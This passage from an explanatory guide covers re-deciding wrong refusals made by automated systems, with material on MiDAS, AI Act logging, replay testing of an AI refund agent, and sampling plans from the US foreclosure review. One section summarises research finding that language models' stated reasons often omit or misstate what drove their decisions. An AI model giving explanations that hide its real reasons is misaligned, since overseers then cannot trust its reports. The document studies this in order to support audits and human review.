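The 44% figure is a reason for caution about human involvement, because staff could make fraud findings by following the same decision trees as the software. An employee's name on a file therefore didn't mean that anyone had exercised independent judgement. The number of automated decisions is also hard to establish. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the findings might fit the description of "auto-adjudication" used in one lawsuit, but it counted nearly two-thirds of the findings it reviewed as decided by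 computer. It reviewed all of them, so it didn't have to settle the definition first.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. Reviewers reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were reluctant to do. In another 15%, staff reached the claimant and obtained new information, and in 7.5% the agency already held information that had arrived after the original decision. More than a fifth of the reversals therefore depended on evidence that the original decision-maker did not have, and a review limited to the original file would have missed many of them.

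The agency had repaid $5.4 million by December 2016, and in August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many people got nothing back because the agency had never collected the penalty. In the group of 6,872, it owed a refund in only 13% of cases. A class action over the harm led to a further $20 million settlement, which received final court approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency had put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000. But the state's supreme court had limited the case to people who first lost money on or after 9 March 2015. MIRS News' *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* reports that 8,205 people were eligible and 3,206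 of them filed claims.

### The records a reviewer needs

Lawyers could work out how MiDAS made decisions from its specifications and decision trees. To explain what an AI agent did in a single case, a reviewer needs:

- the customer's request and the account data as the agent received them
- any documents the agent retrieved, such as a help page, in that day's version
- the prompt and policy text, with version numbers
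- the exact model version and its settings, including how much randomness they allowed
- each call the agent made to another system, and what came back
- the decision, the message to the customer and any reasoning text the vendor makes available
- any change a member of staff made, with the name, time and reason.

If the supplier has an accurate payment history, it can decide most cases again without the other records on this list. It needs those records to explain why the agent decided differently and to find out whether the same cause affected anyone else.

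The EU's AI Act will require less. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, gives the current text. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. The Act sets minimum contents for these logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Article 12 does not specifically require a system that decides on benefits or credit to log the prompt, the model version or the retrieved documents.

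Providers and the organisations that use their systems must both keep logs for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it, unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep their logs under financial services law. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. This documentation would help a reviewer understand how a system was built, but not what it did to a particular customer.

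Under the amending regulation that the European Union adopted in July 2026, standalone high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin in December 2027 are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Michigan finished its review almost four years after the first decisions it covered, so an agency that kept its logs for only six months would no longer have had the logs of those decisions. Keeping logs for years also puts privacy at risk, because they contain private conversations. The supplier could keep the records that bear on each decision for as long as a customer could bring a claim, and delete the rest sooner.

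### Three questions about one refusal

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the mistaken rule was present, whether it changed the result, and what a correct process would have decided. The answers can differ from customer to customer. In this example, the supplier's lawyers have decided that a late payment does not count as missed.

| Customer the agent refused | Was the mistaken rule in the prompt? | Would the agent have approved the refund with the rule corrected? | What should have happened? |
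|---|---|---|---|
| Two missed payments | Yes | Yes | Refund |
| Four missed payments | Yes | No | Refusal |
| Two missed payments and a late one that the billing system recorded as missed | Yes | No, because it would have counted three | Refund |
| One missed payment, but the supplier had already paid the refund by cheque, which the agent could not see | Yes | Yes | Refusal |

The record of prompt versions shows whether the mistaken rule was present when the agent decided a case. A reviewer can test whether the rule changed the result by replaying the case with the old instruction and then with the corrected one. But a replay cannot show what a correct process would have decided, because it repeats every other fault in the agent and its data. A reviewer who relied on replay would miss the customer with the late payment, who is owed £180 by the supplier. To decide that case properly, someone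 has to apply the correct rule to the true facts.

A replay can also mislead if there were several grounds for refusal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which studies AI explanations of refusals made by a separate rule system, notes that no single ground is necessary when more than one would have been enough on its own. If the supplier's prompt had contained two mistaken rules, one about missed payments and another about the age of the account, correcting either one alone might leave the refusal in place. The reviewer would then wrongly conclude that neither rule had mattered, so they need to correct both together.

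### When the agent's answers vary

A single replay proves little when the agent's answers vary. Developers can reduce the variation by making the model always choose the most likely next word. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) used this setting on open models and got the same choice in all 1,264 repeat runs. But if the supplier's live agent allowed some randomness, a replay without it would not show how often the agent might have approved the same request. The reviewer should use the original settings and run each version many times.

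Suppose the old instruction leads to a refusal in 9 runs out of 10, and the corrected one in 2 out of 10. The gap is too wide to plausibly be chance, but the rates themselves are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 55% to almost 100% under the old instruction, and 3% to 56% under the corrected one. If 100 runs of each gave the same proportions, the intervals would narrow to about 82–95% and 13–29%.

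If the customer had missed only one payment, the supplier's actual rule entitled them to the refund. In that case, the two refusals under the corrected instruction were further mistakes by the agent, and the supplier owes the full £180.

Deciding a case again is harder if the correct rule leaves room for judgement. For example, the terms might let the supplier refuse a refund when someone's payment record gives "reasonable cause for concern", while the mistaken instruction treated any missed payment as enough. Two refusals in ten might then be decisions the supplier could properly have made, but nobody can know what the agent would have decided under the correct rule.

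If the two rates are exact, the old instruction refuses 900 of 1,000 identical customers, and the corrected one would refuse 200. At least 700 of the 900 lost their refund because of the mistake, since the corrected instruction would refuse at most 200 of them. At most 800 did, since the corrected instruction would approve only 800 customers in total. The chance that the mistake made the difference for any one refused customer is therefore between 78% (700/900) and 89% (800/900).

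The supplier could pay each refused customer 78% of the refund, about £140. The total would then match the lowest estimate of the loss, £126,000. But every payment would be wrong, because each customer would have received either £180 or nothing. The supplier would also gain from an erratic agent, because the more often the corrected version refused people, the less the supplier would pay each customer.

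Paying everyone in full would cost up to £40 more per customer but seems fairer. Civil courts in common-law countries usually ask whether a fault more likely than not caused a loss and, if so, award the whole loss. Similarly, ASIC says that when a firm has to make assumptions, they should minimise the risk of paying people too little, though it does not expect firms to overpay everyone. In one of its invented examples, a bank samples its files and finds that 78% of customers did not get a fee waiver they were due. Where a customer's file is missing or unclear, the bank refunds the whole fee.

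If the agent refused in only 3 of 10 runs under the old instruction and 2 of 10 under the corrected one, the chance that the mistake caused the original refusal would be between a third and certainty, so replay cannot settle the case. A person should decide it afresh and resolve any remaining doubt in the customer's favour.

### Whether the agent's stated reasons are evidence

Searching the refusal letters for the mistaken rule would miss some wrong refusals, but the agent's explanations may still have some use as evidence. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which leave out something that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite something that did not. A refusal letter that leaves out the missed payment is incomplete. An unsound explanation could lead the reviewer to investigate the wrong cause.

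Researchers test for incomplete explanations by planting a hint in a multiple-choice question. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs, and found that individual models mentioned the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. In a keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. If the supplier kept its refusal letters and deleted the reasoning, it would probably lose the more useful evidence.

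These rates also depend on how they are counted. Young reports that three automated methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For one type of hint, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Rastogi looked for unsound explanations by having small open models choose between candidates with short written profiles, then name something that a rejected candidate's profile lacked. About 32% of the specific complaints were false, because the profile did contain the fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it and asked again. With one group of three models, this moved the choice towards the rejected candidate more than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference was not statistically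 significant with three other models, or when the first three had more candidates to choose from.

In Rastogi's work, irrelevant sentences sometimes changed the models' choices too, so anyone who edits a file to test a stated reason should also make an irrelevant edit for comparison. The software that extracted those choices at first got 17.1% of the checkable responses wrong, recording the option the model had just rejected. A script that reads approvals and refusals from the supplier's logs could make the same kind of mistake, so staff should compare a sample of its results with the original text.

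There is also evidence that explanations are informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make judgements such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted what the first model would say about a slightly different case, with and without its explanation. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of cases and measured the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed:

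(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Actual scores ranged from 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations were more useful than ones other models wrote for it, even when those models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

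Mayne and colleagues found that explanations did not clearly improve with size among the proprietary models, though newer models may explain themselves better. The type of task may matter more. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task well, and that a model may keep writing reasons long after it has settled on an answer. Noticing one missed payment takes little reasoning, so the text accompanying such a refusal may have had little influence on the decision.

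The supplier can review a case because the explanation mentions the missed payment, but should never exclude a customer because the explanation gives some other reason. It should also check the explanation's factual claims against the file. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, checks whether a model's reasons are consistent with the résumé, but cautions that consistency does not show how the model reached its decision. The supplier should preserve the original explanations, because one that another model writes later is likely to be less informative.

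Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of many significant decisions based on high-risk AI systems, including the role the AI played. If an organisation simply forwards the model's own account of a decision, that explanation may be false.

### Using AI to decide the cases again

The supplier can decide most of its 60,000 files without AI. A database query finds 13,000 refusals in which the customer had clearly missed fewer than three payments and met the other conditions, and 43,000 in which the customer had clearly missed three or more. The remaining 4,000 involve late payments, disputes or money credited to the wrong account, so deciding them requires reading the correspondence. An AI system could do this in a day. It reverses 1,900 of the refusals and upholds 2,100.

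Before relying on those results, the supplier should have people decide some of the cases without seeing the AI's answer or the original refusal letter. Reviewers who see an answer first may agree with it because of automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help human overseers guard against. The reviewers also need to know the subject. ASIC expects them to have the training required for the original work, to follow common written guidance, and in some cases to have a colleague check their decisions, especially early on.

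The overall rate of agreement can be misleading. If a quarter of the refusals are wrong, an AI system that upheld every one would still agree with a perfect human reviewer 75% of the time, although its kappa score would be 0. Measuring disagreement separately among the refusals the AI upheld is more useful, because customers wrongly refused in that group will otherwise get nothing and may never find out about the mistake. Suppose people check 300 of the 2,100 upheld refusals and would reverse 15, or 5%. That suggests about 105 mistakes in the whole group, so the supplier has people read the rest. They find 100 wrong refusals in all.

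Low disagreement is reassuring only if the reviewers do not share the original fault. An AI reviewer might run on the same model as the refund agent and misread the policy in the same way, or it might have the old help page among its documents. Even a different model or a human would repeat the agent's mistake if they relied on the same billing screen, which shows late payments as missed. Michigan's staff had a similar problem when they followed the same decision trees as MiDAS. The supplier can detect shared faults by adding test files whose answers it already knows, including some in which the customer's bank statement contradicts the billing record. It can also have people who did not help build the agent check a selection of cases against the original contract and bank records.

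After these checks, the supplier has found 15,000 wrong refusals: 13,000 from the database query, 1,900 that the AI reversed and 100 that people found among those the AI had upheld. At an average of £180 per refusal, the supplier owes these customers £2.7 million before interest. The other 45,000 refusals stand, and the 20,000 without full records are still undecided.

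## Using samples to find and measure errors

The supplier still has 20,000 refusals without full records. To decide one again, staff would have to ask the customer for bank statements or search old correspondence, which takes far longer than a database query. Before committing to this for everyone, the supplier can do it for a few hundred customers and use the results to judge the rest.

### What a sample can show

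A random sample can show whether a cohort contains wrong decisions, and a larger one can show roughly how many. If 30% of the refusals in a sample were wrong, about 30% of the other refused customers are probably owed a refund too, but reviewers can identify them only by deciding each case themselves.

The selection has to be random. *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for examiners at the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, lets examiners choose files by judgement when they want to look at the riskiest ones, but they may not use such a selection to estimate how common errors are. In one of its examples, examiners choose 24 of 100 commercial loans and find five with the wrong accounting status. Four of the five are the riskiest loans, which the examiners picked on purpose. They can report five errors, but saying that 21% of the bank's loans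 are wrong would be misleading. The supplier's complaints can't be used to estimate how common errors are either, because people who complain are not typical of the people it refused.

### How many files it takes to detect errors

Suppose a share p of the decisions in a cohort is wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − p, and the chance that all n decisions in a sample are right is (1 − p)^n. A reviewer who wants at most a 5% chance of missing the problem altogether needs

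(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For p = 3%, this gives 98.4, so the reviewer reads 99 files. OCC uses the same formula, which gives 59 files for an error rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. Dividing 3 by p gives a quick approximation.

The formula leaves out the size of the cohort because it assumes that the cohort is much larger than the sample. Cohort size does affect how many wrong decisions could remain after a sample with no errors. If reviewers find no errors in 99 files, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%. That could still mean up to 15 wrong decisions in a cohort of 500, or up to 1,500 in a cohort of 50,000. Only a full review could rule out errors entirely. An auditor checking whether a bank's controls work may accept the remaining uncertainty, but an organisation that owes money to each person affected has less reason to do so.

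If the reviewers find an error, they can no longer say that the rate is below 3%. According to the OCC's tables, the upper limit rises to 4.7% with one error in 99 files and to 10.3% with five.

When an AI agent has gone through several versions, a sample drawn from all decisions together can miss a short-lived version. If one faulty version handled 1% of the supplier's refusals, a random sample of 99 refusals would include none from that version 37% of the time. Sampling each cohort separately avoids this, but every extra sample is another chance to miss errors. If the supplier has 12 cohorts and 3% of the decisions in each are wrong, samples of 99 would miss the errors in at least one cohort about 45% of the time. To reduce that risk to 5%, the supplier would need to sample 180 files from each cohort, or 2,160 in all.

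### How many files it takes to measure errors

Reviewers usually need more files to measure the error rate than to detect errors. They first choose a precision, the margin they will accept on either side of the estimate, and a confidence level, how often the range within that margin would contain the true rate if they repeated the sampling many times. They also need an expected error rate, the share of decisions they assume to be wrong before they sample.

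In a random sample of n files, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). The margin is z times this, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting the margin equal to e and solving for n gives

n = z²p(1 − p) ÷ e².

For a margin of three percentage points, the required sample depends heavily on the expected error rate:

| Expected error rate | Files needed |
|---|---|
| 3% | 125 |
| 10% | 385 |
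| 30% | 897 |
| 50% | 1,068 |

Reviewers who have no idea of the error rate can assume 50%, which gives the largest sample. If they guess too low, the margin of error will be wider than they planned. For example, a reviewer who expects 3%, reads 125 files and finds that 30% are wrong has a margin of eight percentage points instead of three. The formula gives a sample of zero files when the expected rate is 0%, so reviewers who expect no errors need a sample size chosen for detecting errors rather than measuring their rate.

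Reviewers need fewer files when the sample is a sizeable part of the cohort. The finite-population correction divides the initial sample size, n, by 1 + (n − 1)/N, where N is the number of decisions in the cohort. It reduces a sample of 385 files to about 370 for a cohort of 10,000, and to 218 for a cohort of 500.

A margin of three points can be too wide to be useful when errors are rare. If only 2% of decisions are wrong, an estimate of 2% plus or minus three points leaves a range from zero to 5%. A margin of one point would require a sample of 753 files.

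### The US foreclosure review

In 2011, US bank regulators ordered 14 mortgage servicers to hire consultants to look for errors in foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. Servicers collect mortgage payments and foreclose on borrowers who fall behind. About 4.3 million borrowers were eligible for the review. *Foreclosure Review* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the consultants planned their samples.

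The regulators wanted the consultants to find as many harmed borrowers as possible and to treat similar borrowers alike. Where the regulators expected many errors, they required consultants to read every file instead of a sample. This applied to three categories: borrowers in bankruptcy, military borrowers with legal protection against foreclosure, and cases referred by state or federal agencies. The Federal Reserve, one of the regulators, added earlier complaints about foreclosure, foreclosures completed while a complete request for easier loan terms was pending, and foreclosures on borrowers who were keeping up with terms already agreed. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Foreclosure Review* explains that errors were more likely to have cost these borrowers money. Consultants also had to investigate the complaint of every eligible borrower who requested a review, and more than 510,000 requests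 came in. They could use samples for most other files.

The guidance on sampling specified 3% precision and 95% confidence but no expected error rate. Eight of the 14 reviews used an expected rate of 0%, three used 3% and three used 10%. The consultants also disagreed about what "precision" meant. For example, GAO reports that Consultant A treated 3% as a limit and drew about 100 loans from each category to test whether the error rate was below it. Consultant B treated 3% as a margin of error and drew about 370 loans to estimate the rate to within three points.

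Consultant A would act on a single error, and Consultant B only on five or more. Acting meant asking the regulators whether to draw another sample, look for a pattern in the errors or review the whole category. Consultant B's threshold was not arbitrary, since five is the smallest number of errors in 370 loans that pushes the upper end of the 95% confidence interval above 3%. But the two rules could treat the same category very differently, as the binomial formula shows:

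| True error rate in the category | Chance that Consultant A acts | Chance that Consultant B acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 39% | 4% |
| 1% | 63% | 31% |
| 2% | 87% | 86% |
| 3% | 95% | 99% |

In a category of 10,000 loans with an error rate of 1%, about 100 borrowers would have a claim. Consultant A would be twice as likely as Consultant B to look further for them. At error rates above 2%, Consultant B's larger sample is slightly more likely to lead to action, and it gives a much better estimate of how many borrowers were harmed. GAO calculates that two errors in 100 loans would mean between 240 and 7,040 harmed borrowers in a population of 100,000. Eight errors in 370 loans is a similar proportion, but it narrows the range to between 940 and 4,220.

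Regulators' staff told GAO that the plans differed because the servicers' loans and data systems differed. That is a good reason for consultants to sort loans into different categories, but it does not explain why one error should lead to more work at one bank when four errors lead to none at another. OCC had approved the plans and only later realised that the consultants were using different expected error rates.

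Small samples were probably attractive because each full review took so much work. The Federal Reserve reports that a full review of one file took an average of 44 hours at four of the servicers it supervised. At that pace, 100 reviews take 4,400 hours and 370 take about 16,300. A refund request is much quicker to check, so the supplier has less reason to keep its sample small.

### Why nobody could compare the results

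The regulators could not have published reliable error rates by state. Only one of the 14 reviews used samples designed in a way that might support estimates for particular states, and some consultants sampled as few as one or five loans from a state. One error in five loans is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. Consultants also used different categories. Some sorted requests for easier loan terms by programme, for example, and others by the reason for refusal. Where categories overlapped, anyone adding up the errors could have counted the same loan twice.

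Regulators said they had not considered error rates because the samples were meant to find harmed borrowers. GAO thought the consultants could have measured error rates too. It also pointed out that publishing useful results would have helped restore public confidence, another of the review's goals.

GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014) reports that by December 2012, consultants reviewing foreclosures at 11 servicers had found errors causing financial harm in 0% to 23.9% of completed files, depending on the servicer. But the consultants had finished only about 14% of the files due for review, and they differed in which files they reviewed first. At one servicer, reviewers found harm in 1.1% of the completed files they had sampled and in 26.2% of those that borrowers had asked them to review. At another, the rates were 24.6% and 0.8%. A single rate for either servicer would therefore depend mostly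 on the mix of sampled and borrower-requested files its reviewers had completed.

Even the overall error rate is uncertain. The OCC used 6.5% in its estimates, while the Federal Reserve later reported 4,670 harmful errors in 103,820 completed files, or 4.5%. The consultants warned that the files might not be representative and that they had classified errors differently.

### Knowing when to stop looking

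When consultants found errors in a category of loans, the regulators expected them to look for something the faulty loans had in common, such as the same foreclosure lawyer, and then search for other loans that shared it. This is a sensible way to find the people affected, but the sample must contain enough errors to reveal a pattern. If 3% of loans are faulty, a sample of 100 contains about three faulty loans and a sample of 370 contains about 11. GAO suggested that larger first samples might have found harmed borrowers sooner, because consultants with small samples might have had to sample repeatedly before seeing a pattern. None of the consultants had submitted a plan for this second search before regulators ended most of the reviews in January 2013 and turned to payments instead.

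Federal Reserve staff expected consultants to keep sampling loan files until they found no more errors. GAO objected that reaching that point would not show that the consultants had found most of the errors, unless they had examined a large majority of the files. If 1% of the remaining files contain errors, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The consultants would then stop, even if thousands of files remained and dozens of them contained errors.

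GAO recommended comparing the number of harmed borrowers a consultant had found with an estimate from a random baseline sample of everyone eligible. Most consultants had included such a sample, of about 100 to 6,500 loans, but had not designed it for this comparison. OCC later told GAO that two servicers that continued their reviews had used stronger sampling methods than the regulators required.

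The supplier found that 15,000 of the 60,000 refusals with full records were wrong. It can check this work with a baseline sample, by drawing 1,000 of the 60,000 at random and having independent reviewers decide them again. If the reviewers find about 250 wrong refusals, that matches the supplier's result. If they find 320, the true total is probably between 17,500 and 20,900, and the supplier has missed thousands of people. The reviewers' notes on the missed cases would show where to look next.

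### When the reviewers make mistakes

The usual formulas measure only the uncertainty that comes from reviewing a sample instead of every file. They hold only if reviewers decide each file correctly, which was doubtful in the foreclosure review. Each consultant wrote its own questions for reviewers, and one had about 2,600 while another had 16,000. Law firms advising the consultants often interpreted state foreclosure rules differently. The regulators read some of the questions but did not compare them across reviews. They also kept revising their guidance, so consultants had to retrain staff and redo files.

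If reviewers overlook one wrong decision in five, a cohort with a 3% error rate appears to have a 2.4% rate, and a detection sample has to grow from 99 files to 124. If they mistakenly fault one correct decision in 100, a sample of 99 files from a cohort with no errors has a 63% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The effect on an estimate depends on how common errors really are. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of wrong decisions and mistakenly fault 5% of correct ones. The rate they observe is then

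observed rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate).

If they observe an error rate of 30%, the true rate is about 29%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. But if the true rate is 1%, they will observe about 6%, and most of the decisions they report as errors will be correct. A larger sample would only measure the wrong figure more precisely.

The supplier can estimate these rates with test files like the ones it used to check its AI reviewer. A second person should also check every error before it triggers further work, and a random selection of the files that reviewers passed. Checking only the errors would make the estimate too low.

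### The supplier's 20,000 refusals

The 20,000 refusals with missing files should be sampled because their error rate may differ from that of the 60,000 with full records. A quarter of those 60,000 were wrong, and the same rate would mean 5,000 more wrong refusals. But the missing files are the oldest ones, so these refusals come from the first weeks of the mistaken rule. Customers who asked for refunds then, just after winter, may have been more likely to have missed a single large bill.

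The supplier therefore draws a sample. It doesn't know what error rate to expect, so it assumes 50% and accepts a margin of error of five percentage points. The formula gives 385 customers, which the supplier rounds up to 400. It uses a random number generator to pick them from the list it still has of everyone it refused. Reviewers ask each customer for bank statements, compare them with whatever records the supplier still holds, and apply the correct rule. They find that 120 of the 400 refusals were wrong.

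The estimated error rate is 30%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or 4.5 points. The finite-population correction would reduce the margin only to 4.4 points. The supplier can be 95% confident that between 25.5% and 34.5% of the refusals were wrong, which is about 5,100 to 6,900 people. The figure of 5,000 taken from the other files is just below this range. At £180 each, the supplier owes these customers between about £0.9 million and £1.2 million before interest.

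The supplier can now set aside enough money, but it knows the names of only 120 of the people it owes. Roughly 5,000 to 6,800 others are among the 19,600 customers it did not sample. It would have to contact another 400 people to double the number of names, and all 20,000 to find everyone.

### Sampling from groups within the cohort

The supplier might do better with stratified sampling, in which reviewers divide the cohort into groups and draw a random sample from each. Suppose 12,000 of the 20,000 customers paid by direct debit and 8,000 paid in other ways. The supplier expects more wrong refusals among the direct debit customers, because an automatic payment may fail once or twice without the customer falling far behind.

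If the supplier samples each group in proportion to its size, it takes 240 direct debit customers and 160 others. Suppose 108 of the direct debit customers (45%) and 12 of the others (7.5%) were wrongly refused. The overall error rate is still 30%, but the margin of error shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to 4.1. A simple random sample would need about 77 more customers to achieve the same margin. The sample also shows that direct debit customers account for nine in ten of the wrong refusals, so the supplier knows whom to contact first.

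A sample of 200 customers from each group would need to be weighted. At the same error rates, it would contain 90 wrong refusals among direct debit customers and 15 in the other group, or 105 out of 400. The raw figure of 26% is too low because direct debit customers are 60% of the cohort but only half of the sample. Weighting each group by its share of the cohort gives 0.6 × 45% + 0.4 × 7.5% = 30%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 750 people too low.

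Small groups need particular care. In one of the OCC's examples, examiners sample 31 loans from three sales channels in proportion to each channel's size. Both errors they find are among the five loans from the smallest channel. Five loans are too few to support an error rate for that channel, but the result is a good reason to draw a new sample from it.

### When customers do not reply

The supplier was lucky to get evidence from all 400 customers. Suppose only 240 had replied, and 72 of their refusals, again 30%, were wrong. The formula would give a margin of 5.8 points, but it assumes a random sample, and these 240 customers chose to reply.

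Nobody knows whether the other 160 refusals were right. The error rate in the sample could be anywhere from 18%, if all of them were right, to 58%, if all were wrong. Across the cohort, that is between 3,600 and 11,600 people, even before allowing for sampling error. The true rate is unlikely to be at either extreme, but it could be above or below 30%. Customers who know they missed many payments have little reason to look for old bank statements, and their absence would make the estimate too high. Customers who have moved house because of money trouble may never see the letter, and if many of them were wrongly refused, the estimate would be too low.

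Replacing the missing customers with people who are willing to reply would restore the sample to 400 without solving the problem. It is better to pick 40 of the 160 at random and pursue them by every reasonable means, such as telephoning in the evening or offering to request the statements for them. Suppose the supplier reaches all 40 and finds eight wrong refusals, or 20%. It then weights the two groups by their share of the original sample:

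0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% = 26%.

The margin is about six points, so the estimate is between 4,000 and 6,400 people. This range is wider than the one from the original 400 replies, but it no longer depends on a guess about the people who did not answer.

Some customers will reply but have no proof. In the foreclosure review, under guidance issued in March 2012, consultants had to treat missing key documents as errors by the servicer, but the question of payment was left until later. This protects people from the consequences of bad record-keeping, but it also counts missing records together with wrong decisions in the error rate. The supplier should record each refusal as right, wrong or impossible to determine. It can still give people in the last group the benefit of the doubt when deciding what to pay them, but it should publish its estimate both with and without them.

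### A sampling plan

The supplier should write its plan before it draws any files, because it may be tempted to change the rules if it sees an unwelcome result. OCC forbids examiners to change the confidence level or the error rate they are testing for once they have selected the files. It also requires a new sample if they decide to test more items. Repeated sampling is especially risky. A sample of 99 files from a cohort with a 3% error rate has about a 5% chance of containing no errors, but if the supplier draws five such samples and reports only the best, the chance of reporting no errors rises to 22%.

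A workable plan for the supplier would be:

1. List every decision in each cohort, and define in writing what counts as a wrong one. Count people or decisions, not individual mistakes, so that a file with three mistakes counts once.
2. Review every file in any cohort where errors are already known to be common or could cause severe harm. Do the same wherever a database query can settle the cases cheaply.
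3. In each remaining cohort, draw 99 files at random to test for an error rate of 3% with 95% confidence. Use 180 files if there are 12 cohorts and the supplier wants that confidence for all of them together. Save the random numbers so that somebody else can reproduce the selection.
4. Have a second person check every error within two working days, along with one in ten of the files that reviewers passed.
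5. Where customers have to supply evidence, pursue a random quarter of those who do not reply, and weight the results.
6. At the end, compare the number of wrong decisions found with the estimate from a baseline sample.

The plan should also say what each result will lead to:

| Result | What the supplier does |
|---|---|
| No errors in a detection sample | Stops work on the cohort but keeps the files, and records that up to 3% of the decisions may still be wrong |
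| One confirmed error | Corrects it immediately and looks for the cause. If a database search can find everyone with the same problem, runs the search. If not, draws a new sample to estimate the error rate |
| An error with an unfamiliar cause | Also tests neighbouring cohorts for it |
| So many early errors that the problem is plainly widespread | Stops sampling and treats the whole cohort as needing redress, without quoting an error rate from the unfinished sample |
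| A wider margin than planned | Recalculates the sample size using the rate it found, and draws a new sample of that size |
| A baseline estimate well above the number found | Reopens the review, starting with the kinds of case it missed |

The supplier can use the detection sample's result to plan the estimation sample. If it found two errors in 99 files, OCC's tables put the upper limit on the error rate at 6.2%. Using that as the expected error rate, the formula gives 249 files for a margin of three percentage points. A margin of one point requires 2,235 files, and if the cohort is small, it may be simpler to read every file.

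## Choosing between checking every file and paying by category

The supplier estimates from its sample that about 6,000 of the 20,000 refusals with missing records were wrong, but it can name only 120 of the people affected. It could find the rest by asking every customer for bank statements and deciding each case again. Or it could make a category payment, a set sum for everyone in a cohort, without deciding each case.

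### A simple cost test

Let p be the share of refusals that were wrong, L the average loss and c the cost of checking one file. If the supplier checks everyone, it spends c on each file and then pays L to the share p, so the average cost is c + pL. If it pays everyone, the cost is L. Checking is cheaper when

c + pL < L, or c < (1 − p)L.

The right-hand side is the average amount per file that the supplier saves by not paying people it was right to refuse. If p is 30% and L is £180, this is £126. Given the sample's margin of error, the threshold is somewhere between £118 and £134.

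If each case in the sample cost £120 to check, checking all 20,000 at that price would cost £2.4 million. Refunds would add £1.08 million, bringing the total to £3.48 million. (For simplicity, this counts the 400 sampled customers again.) Paying everyone would cost £3.6 million. The difference of about 3% is too small to decide between the two options.

The supplier should first look for cheaper evidence. If its own bank still has records of the payments it received, a check might cost £20, and checking everyone would save more than £2 million.

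### What the test leaves out

Some checks are inconclusive, for example because the customer has no bank statements. If the supplier then gives the customer the benefit of the doubt, it pays for both the check and the refund. If only 60% of checks give a clear answer, and the error rate is the same among the rest, checking is cheaper than paying everyone only when it costs less than about £76 a file (60% of £126). At £120 a file, paying everyone would be cheaper.

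Checking would also take twenty reviewers 67 weeks if each finished 15 files a week. Interest for the delay hardly affects the calculation, since a year's interest at 8% on the wrong refusals averages about £4 per file across all the files. But a customer who has borrowed at a high rate to pay a bill may lose far more than 8% by waiting.

If reviewers recognise 90% of wrong refusals but wrongly overturn 5% of correct ones, they will deny refunds to about 600 people who are owed one and pay about 700 who are not. The total bill is almost the same as with perfect reviewers, so the supplier would not notice these mistakes from its spending.

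The test also treats everyone's loss as equal. Suppose five customers lost £60, £90, £120, £180 and £450. Paying each of them the average, £180, gives the right total but leaves the customer who lost £450 short by £270. To leave few people short, the supplier would have to pay a higher set sum, F, and checking would be cheaper whenever c is below F − pL. If F were £320, that threshold would rise from £126 to £266. Widely varying losses are therefore a reason to check every file, or at least to divide the cohort.

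Paying everyone also raises a question of fairness, because it would give £2.52 million to about 14,000 people who were not entitled to it, at the expense of the supplier's owners or its other customers. This would not harm the people the supplier wrongly refused if they still got their full £180, but they would lose out if the total were fixed in advance. For example, if the supplier divided the £1.08 million it owes equally among all 20,000 people, each would get £54, less than a third of what those wrongly refused had lost.

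### Assumptions in the customer's favour

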